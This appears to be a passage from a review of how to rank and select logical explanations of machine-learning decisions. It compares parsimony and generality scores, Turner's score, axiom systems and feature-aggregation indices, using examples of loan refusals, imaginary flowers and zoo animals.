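Some studies of rule explanations cannot rank rules because they don't compare them. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people read two program-generated explanations, each for a different scenario. Nine of the 12 said each explanation made sense immediately. This suggests the explanations are readable, but a shorter or more general version might have done better or worse.

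*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares types of explanation for loan decisions. Twelve participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, and eleven said examples were easy to understand and a fast way to compare applications. People who saw counterfactual explanations reported understanding their explanations less well than people who saw the importance of each feature. These answers could help a lender choose a type of explanation, but not one explanation from thousands of the same type.

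High ratings are also weak evidence of usefulness. According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations based on rules and examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. The review also cites a survey in which user studies often gave inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. A lender that ranked explanations by how convincing customers found them might therefore select those that make customers accept mistakes.

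### Shortening and widening the same explanation

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) come closer to testing parsimony and generality by how they affect what people can do. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, they taught people to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. They simplified the explanations in two ways, which one of their examples illustrates. In it, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, grows in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves.

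- *Removal* drops a condition that does not distinguish between the flowers in the set. If all of them have spiky leaves, the explanation need not mention it.
- *Clustering* merges values that lead to the same result. The explanation of a flower that grows in water then says "water or mud" instead of "water".

Removal shortens an explanation without changing which of these flowers it covers. Clustering makes an explanation cover more flowers without removing a condition, and the result is much like the inflated explanations of Izza and colleagues.

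The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which received either full explanations or explanations simplified by clustering, removal, or both. For each kind of plant or mushroom, participants studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations. Clustering significantly improved accuracy, and removal significantly reduced the time participants took to answer.

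This suggests that coverage can improve what people learn from an explanation, while brevity mainly saves effort. Accuracy probably improved because clustering shows readers that mud has the same effect as water, which they would otherwise have to infer. Supporters of generality also say its main advantage is that it informs people about cases beyond the one in front of them.

The experiment compared versions of one explanation, so it does not show which of two rival explanations is better. A lender choosing between {home, guarantor} and the three-literal alternative can't merge them into a single list of conditions that must all hold. Whether a condition can be removed safely also depends on the population. If a flower lacked spiky leaves, the shortened explanation could wrongly predict a scent, and an experiment that used only spiky flowers would not detect the error.

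## Choosing when the criteria disagree

No experiment has measured how much extra coverage makes up for one more literal, so anyone who ranks explanations by both criteria needs a rule for combining them. The refused loan applicant's two counterfactual explanations are a useful test of such a rule because each scores higher on one criterion. {deposit} has a parsimony of 1 and a generality of 3/64, while {home, guarantor} has a parsimony of 1/2 and a generality of 15/64.

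The table compares averaging, which Boumazouza and colleagues mention, with other common rules.

| Rule | {deposit} | {home, guarantor} | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.52 | 0.37 | {deposit} |
| Product of the two scores | 0.05 | 0.12 | {home, guarantor} |
| Parsimony first, generality as tie-breaker | 1 | 1/2 | {deposit} |
| Generality first, parsimony as tie-breaker | 3/64 | 15/64 | {home, guarantor} |
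| Most general with at most one literal | 3/64 | too long | {deposit} |
| Most general with at most two literals | 3/64 | 15/64 | {home, guarantor} |
| Keep whatever no other explanation beats on both | kept | kept | both |

A weighted average can go either way. With weight w on parsimony, {deposit} ranks first if

w + (1 − w) × 3/64 > w/2 + (1 − w) × 15/64,

which is true when w is greater than 3/11, or about 27%. A user who gave generality 70% of the weight would still get the shorter explanation.

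### The scale sets the price of a literal

The switching point of 3/11 depends on the formulas for the scores. The loan model has six features, so 1 − size/6 would be just as valid a parsimony score as 1/size. This score gives {deposit} 5/6 and {home, guarantor} 4/6, and {home, guarantor} now has a slightly higher plain average, 0.45 to 0.44.

Rescaling generality can also reverse the result. If the user divides each generality score by the highest one on the list, the scores become 1/5 and 1. {home, guarantor} then has the higher plain average, 0.75 to 0.60, and the switching point moves from 3/11 to 8/13. Rescaling also makes the order of two explanations depend on what else is on the list. If the list contained a third explanation that held for half of all instances, the rescaled scores would be 3/32 and 15/32, and {deposit} would again rank above {home, guarantor}. ASTERYX suggests a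 "relative parsimony" that compares an explanation's length with those of the others, which could have the same effect.

The parsimony scale determines how much an added literal must increase generality to offset the loss of parsimony. With 1/size and equal weights, a second literal must raise generality by 50 percentage points, but a third by only 17. Averaging the scores this way imposes thresholds that few users would choose deliberately.

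If all features are yes/no and the neighbourhood is the whole feature space, a longer explanation can never gain enough generality to make up for its lower parsimony. An explanation with k + 1 literals holds for at most 1/2^(k+1) of all inputs, because an input must match all k + 1 values. Going from k literals to k + 1 lowers parsimony by 1/(k(k + 1)), which is always more than 1/2^(k+1). The plain average therefore ranks explanations by parsimony and uses generality only to break ties, so the user who thought both criteria counted equally is mistaken.

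Multiplying the two scores avoids part of the problem, since scaling every generality score by the same number does not change the order. An explanation with twice as many literals ranks higher whenever its coverage is more than double. But the order still depends on the formula for parsimony. With 1/size³ instead of 1/size, {deposit} would rank first. The order also depends on the radius. At radius 1, the generality scores are 3/7 and 4/7, so the products are 3/7 and 2/7 and {deposit} ranks first.

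A clearer method is to state the trade-off directly, so that people who disagree can see what they disagree about. Among the lender's past applicants, the three-literal sufficient reason about job, payments and debts covers 260 more people than {home, guarantor}. The longer reason is better for anyone who thinks this extra coverage justifies one more literal.

### Rules that use only the order

Putting one criterion first removes the problem of scale, because explanations are compared on length and coverage separately. However, the second criterion then matters only when explanations tie on the first. Ties in length are common, so the choice often depends on generality even when parsimony comes first, as it did for the FICO credit records. If generality comes first, length may hardly matter, because ties in coverage are rarer in large datasets. For example, the five-condition rule for poisonous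 mushrooms would rank above the one-condition rule because it covers 32 more mushrooms out of about 2,200.

Treating small differences in coverage as ties, and breaking ties in favor of the shorter explanation, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose A covers 100 records with three literals, B covers 96 with two and C covers 92 with one, and differences below 5 count as ties. B beats A because it is shorter, C beats B for the same reason, and A beats C because it covers 8 more records. The user can avoid this by comparing every explanation with the highest coverage on the list. Only A and B are within 5 records of the highest, and the user chooses B because it is shorter.

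A cap on length has a similar advantage, since a user can judge "at most four literals" without knowing any formula. It also fits the evidence on memory limits. Within the cap, length no longer counts, so a four-literal explanation is chosen over a three-literal one even if it covers only one more record. The reverse rule sets a minimum coverage and selects the shortest explanation that reaches it. With a minimum of 10% of all instances, it would select {home, guarantor}.

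In *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, Iser proposes using a solver to apply such rules. Each criterion becomes an objective in a MaxSAT problem, where the solver looks for the assignment that satisfies as many logical clauses as possible. Thresholds on the objectives shorten the list of explanations. Criteria based on a dataset, including generality, are harder to encode. Iser also lists *anomaly*, which favours the conditions that explain the fewest data points, because people often pick unusual events as explanations. A scientist looking for a surprising hypothesis might therefore want to reverse the generality ranking.

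The most cautious rule discards an explanation only if another is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. It needs no weights and keeps at most one combination of scores for each length, so explanations of up to seven literals leave at most seven combinations to compare. However, several explanations can share a combination. In the majority vote over 15 features, all 6,435 sufficient reasons do, so the rule keeps them all.

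This rule also keeps explanations that no weighted average would select. Suppose three explanations have one, two and three literals and cover 5%, 10% and 40% of the records. None beats another on both criteria, so the rule keeps all three. But if the parsimony score is 1/size, no choice of weights gives the two-literal explanation the highest average. A user who needed at most two literals and more than 5% coverage would choose that explanation.

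### Turner's score

Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, does not score simplicity at all. The user decides beforehand which explanations are simple enough, for instance those with a single condition, and the method then picks the one that is true of the instance and has the highest value of

S(E) = P(E | f = 1) − P(E | f = 0).

The first term is the share of instances with output 1 that satisfy the explanation E, and the second is the same share among instances with output 0. An empty explanation fits every instance, so it scores 0. An explanation that matched the classifier exactly would score 1.

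If p is the share of instances with output 1, the covariance of E and f is p(1 − p) × S(E). Since p is the same for every explanation, ranking by S is the same as ranking by covariance with the output. For a sufficient reason for an output of 1, the second term of S(E) is 0, so the score is the reason's coverage divided by p. Turner's ranking of these reasons is therefore the same as ranking them by generality over the same instances.

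With exceptions, the score combines coverage and precision. The table shows this score for the majority vote over five features, which outputs 1 for half of the 32 possible inputs.

| Features fixed at 1 | P(E given f = 1) | P(E given f = 0) | Score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4/16 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 7/16 | 1/16 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 11/16 | 5/16 | 0.375 | 0.6875 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

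The one-literal and two-literal explanations tie, although the shorter one has two and a half times the rate of exceptions. Removing the second literal adds four correct instances and four exceptions, which cancel out. Someone who needs high precision would have to require it separately.

Turner tested the method on German credit data with 48 features, allowing only one condition per explanation. Four explanations were enough for the whole test set:

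- no checking account (score 0.491);
- past payment delays or worse (0.275);
- existing loans (0.256);
- a loan of less than 22 months (0.244).

The last condition applied to only 1% of cases, and Turner could not say why the model treated shorter loans as riskier. The short list is easy to read, but the low scores show that most of its conditions match the model only loosely. When Turner restricted the model to credit history and checking account status, the features behind 99% of the explanations, the restricted model disagreed with the original on 22.4% of the test cases.

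### What axioms can settle

Another approach is to write down requirements that every explanation method should meet, called *axioms*, and work out which methods satisfy them. Cooper and Amgoud state seven for data with constraints:

- *success*: every instance gets at least one explanation;
- *non-triviality*: no explanation is empty;
- *irreducibility*: no explanation contains a superfluous literal;
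- *coherence*: no possible instance satisfies explanations of two different predictions;
- *consistency*: every explanation respects the constraints;
- *independence*: no explanation of a decision strictly subsumes another;
- *non-equivalence*: no two explanations of a decision have the same coverage.

They prove that one method can satisfy all seven, but only one of the 11 types of explanation they compare does. It consists of subset-minimal coverage-based explanations, keeping just one from each group with identical coverage.

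This helps anyone who wants explanations that are both general and free of superfluous literals, but none of the seven axioms uses the number of literals or instances. For the applicant with two sufficient reasons, {home, guarantor} and the three-literal alternative both remain, because neither subsumes the other.

The requirements stop being compatible when the method sees only a sample. Amgoud and colleagues adapt success, irreducibility and coherence to samples and add seven more axioms:

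- *feasibility*: an explanation contains only the instance's own values;
- *validity*: no instance in the sample satisfies the explanation but gets a different prediction;
- *completeness*: the method returns every explanation that is feasible and valid;
- *strong completeness*: it returns every set of the instance's values that guarantees the prediction for all possible inputs;
- *strong irreducibility*: no literal is superfluous when all possible inputs count;
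- *monotonicity*: enlarging the sample never removes an explanation;
- *counter-monotonicity*: enlarging the sample never adds one.

Their theorem states that no method can satisfy all the axioms in any of these sets:

1. feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility;
2. feasibility, coherence and completeness;
3. strong irreducibility and strong completeness;
4. feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility and monotonicity;
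5. feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility and counter-monotonicity.

They also prove that the list is complete. Any combination that includes feasibility and validity but none of these five sets is possible.

A small example proves the last two. Suppose another lender approves anyone with a home or a guarantor, and the sample contains one refused applicant with neither and one approved applicant with only a guarantor. The only valid explanation of the refusal without a superfluous literal is {no guarantor}. Adding an approved applicant with a home but no guarantor makes that explanation invalid, and the only such explanation is now {no home, no guarantor}, so enlarging the sample has removed one explanation and added another.

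Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up irreducibility, because people may have a legal right to an explanation and incoherent explanations can be wrong. This can make explanations much longer. In the dataset they use, which has 101 zoo animals and 16 features, {gives milk} is enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal, and {feathers} is enough to explain why a crow is a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but one that did would satisfy both explanations. One of their coherent methods accepts only explanations that conflict with no other valid explanation, and it needs 14 literals for the antelope. Another method explains a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample, rather than the model itself. Its explanations are coherent and short: one literal for the antelope and two for the crow, {no milk, feathers}.

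Amgoud and Cooper prove similar results for counterfactual explanations, even when the method can examine every possible input. Their nine axioms cover two styles of explanation, one listing current values to change and the other listing new values to adopt. Success, non-triviality and feasibility keep their meanings. The other six are:

- *equivalence*: instances with the same prediction get the same explanations;
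- *coreness*: an explanation contains only values shared by every instance with that prediction;
- *sceptical validity*: changing all the listed values reverses the prediction, whatever the new values are;
- *novelty*: an explanation contains none of the instance's current values;
- *strong validity*: every instance with the listed values gets a different prediction;
- *weak validity*: putting the listed values into this instance gives a different prediction.

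No method can satisfy success together with any of these combinations:

1. non-triviality and coreness;
2. feasibility and sceptical validity;
3. novelty and strong validity;
4. non-triviality, feasibility and novelty;
5. feasibility and weak validity;
6. non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility;
7. non-triviality, equivalence and novelty.

Every combination of axioms is possible except those that these seven conflicts or the logical links between axioms rule out. Some of the conflicts are simple. In the fourth, for example, an explanation must consist of the instance's own values and also contain none of them, so it can only be empty.

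The second conflict arises in their example of a model that recommends an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. It would still do so if the day were mild, if the friend preferred climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. So no set of features guarantees a different recommendation whatever new values they take. This conflict disappears with yes/no features, because each value can change in only one way and some set of changes always changes the prediction.

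All seven results depend on success, and so do the five for samples, because both forms of completeness imply it. None of these results applies to a method that may sometimes return no explanation, but such a method is a poor choice for people who have just been refused a loan, because they may get no explanation.

A designer can use the theorems to identify guarantees that a method cannot provide, but not to choose between {deposit} and {home, guarantor}. With yes/no features, both satisfy feasibility and sceptical validity, and no axiom specifies how many instances should offset one extra literal.

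### Showing more than one explanation

With only two candidates, the simplest answer is to show both. The refused applicant would read three literals in total and could choose the easier change. For longer lists, the user has to select a small set, and the best set may not be the highest-ranked explanations.

If the aim is to cover as many cases as possible with a set of explanations, a program can start with the explanation that covers the most cases, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most remaining cases. The resulting set always covers at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of the same size. This method works well when a few explanations cover most cases, as with the images that Canizales and colleagues studied.

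Another aim is diversity, which Amgoud and Cooper list among the properties required of counterfactual explanations in earlier work. Diversity can conflict with coverage, as it does for the House member with three sufficient reasons. Over all possible inputs, {X4, X5} and {X5, X12} together cover 3/8, and any other pair covers 5/16. But the pair with the most coverage is also the least diverse, because its reasons share one of their three distinct literals, while those in the other pairs share one of four.

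Diversity makes it harder to hide a feature. In the majority vote over 15 features, each sufficient reason has eight literals, so two reasons with only one feature in common mention all 15 between them. A lender who had to show such a pair could not leave out the applicant's age. However, the reader has to read 16 literals instead of eight, and may wrongly think that both lists have to be true at once.

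### Combining explanations into feature scores

Biradar, Izza and colleagues argue in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* that a single explanation can leave out too much. Their example is a model that approves loans for anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with a bank balance above 50,000. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three sufficient reasons for approval, and giving only one omits the features in the other two.

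They combine all the sufficient reasons into one score per feature and propose three ways to do it:

- the *Holler-Packel index* counts the sufficient reasons that contain the feature;
- the *Deegan-Packel index* adds up 1/size for those reasons;
- the *responsibility index* is 1/size for the shortest of them.

ASTERYX also scores features in three ways. *Involvement* is the share of a decision's explanations that contain the feature, so it gives the same ranking as the Holler-Packel index. *Feature generality* is the same share computed over all explanations found in the neighbourhood. *Feature responsibility* is 1 divided by the average length of the explanations that contain the feature.

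The table applies most of these scores to the House member's sufficient reasons, {X4, X5}, {X5, X12} and {X4, X9, X12}.

| Vote | Involvement | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility index | ASTERYX responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X5 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X4 | 2/3 | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| X12 | 2/3 | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| X9 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All five rank X9 last, but only two distinguish X5 from X4 and X12. The question of how much length should matter therefore now applies to ranking features rather than explanations. In the loan example, Biradar and colleagues consider the credit score more relevant than age because it is sufficient alone. The Holler-Packel index assigns 1 to both features, while the other two indices assign 1 to the credit score and 1/2 to age.

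Each index is provably the only one with a certain set of properties, so choosing properties amounts to choosing an index. Some desirable properties are also provably incompatible. Suppose a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it, features in no explanation score 0, and the scores for each decision add up to 1. If {x1} is a decision's only explanation, x1 must score 1. Likewise, x2 must score 1 when {x2} is the only explanation. In a decision with both explanations, each feature keeps its score of 1, so the total is 2 instead of the required 1.

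Feature scores are useful for finding a feature that a model's owner wants to hide. Biradar and colleagues tested a model of reoffending risk that used only race for realistic inputs and switched to unrelated features for unrealistic ones, which makes the results of sampling-based methods misleading. LIME never ranked race among the top three features. The responsibility index ranked it first for 92.1% of the people tested, and the other two indices did so for 84.5%. However, the responsibility index produced many ties and also ranked each unrelated feature first in about 60% of cases.

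Like other scores for single features, the indices show the applicant that age matters but not that it matters only for education loans. They also require listing every sufficient reason, which is infeasible when a decision has hundreds of trillions.

### Rankings based on the user's preferences

Biradar and colleagues contrast their indices with a 2022 proposal by Audemard and colleagues, which selects one explanation according to preferences over the candidates. One simple way to express these preferences is to give each literal a weight and choose the explanation with the lowest total. Weighting every literal 1 selects for parsimony. For sufficient reasons with independent features, weighting each literal by its surprisal in bits selects for generality.

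Costs can include information that neither parsimony nor generality uses. A refused applicant who is about to buy a home and has a relative willing to act as guarantor might assign a cost of 1 to buying the home, 2 to adding the guarantor and 10 to a large deposit. {home, guarantor} then has a total cost of 3 and ranks first, although it is longer than {deposit}. An applicant with savings but no such relative would get {deposit} instead.

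The result depends on who sets the costs. A lender that assigned a high cost to age would rarely have to mention it. Applicants can set their own costs for changes they might make, since they know their circumstances better than the lender does. Setting costs for sufficient reasons is harder, because few applicants know which of the model's features they want to hear about before they read an explanation.
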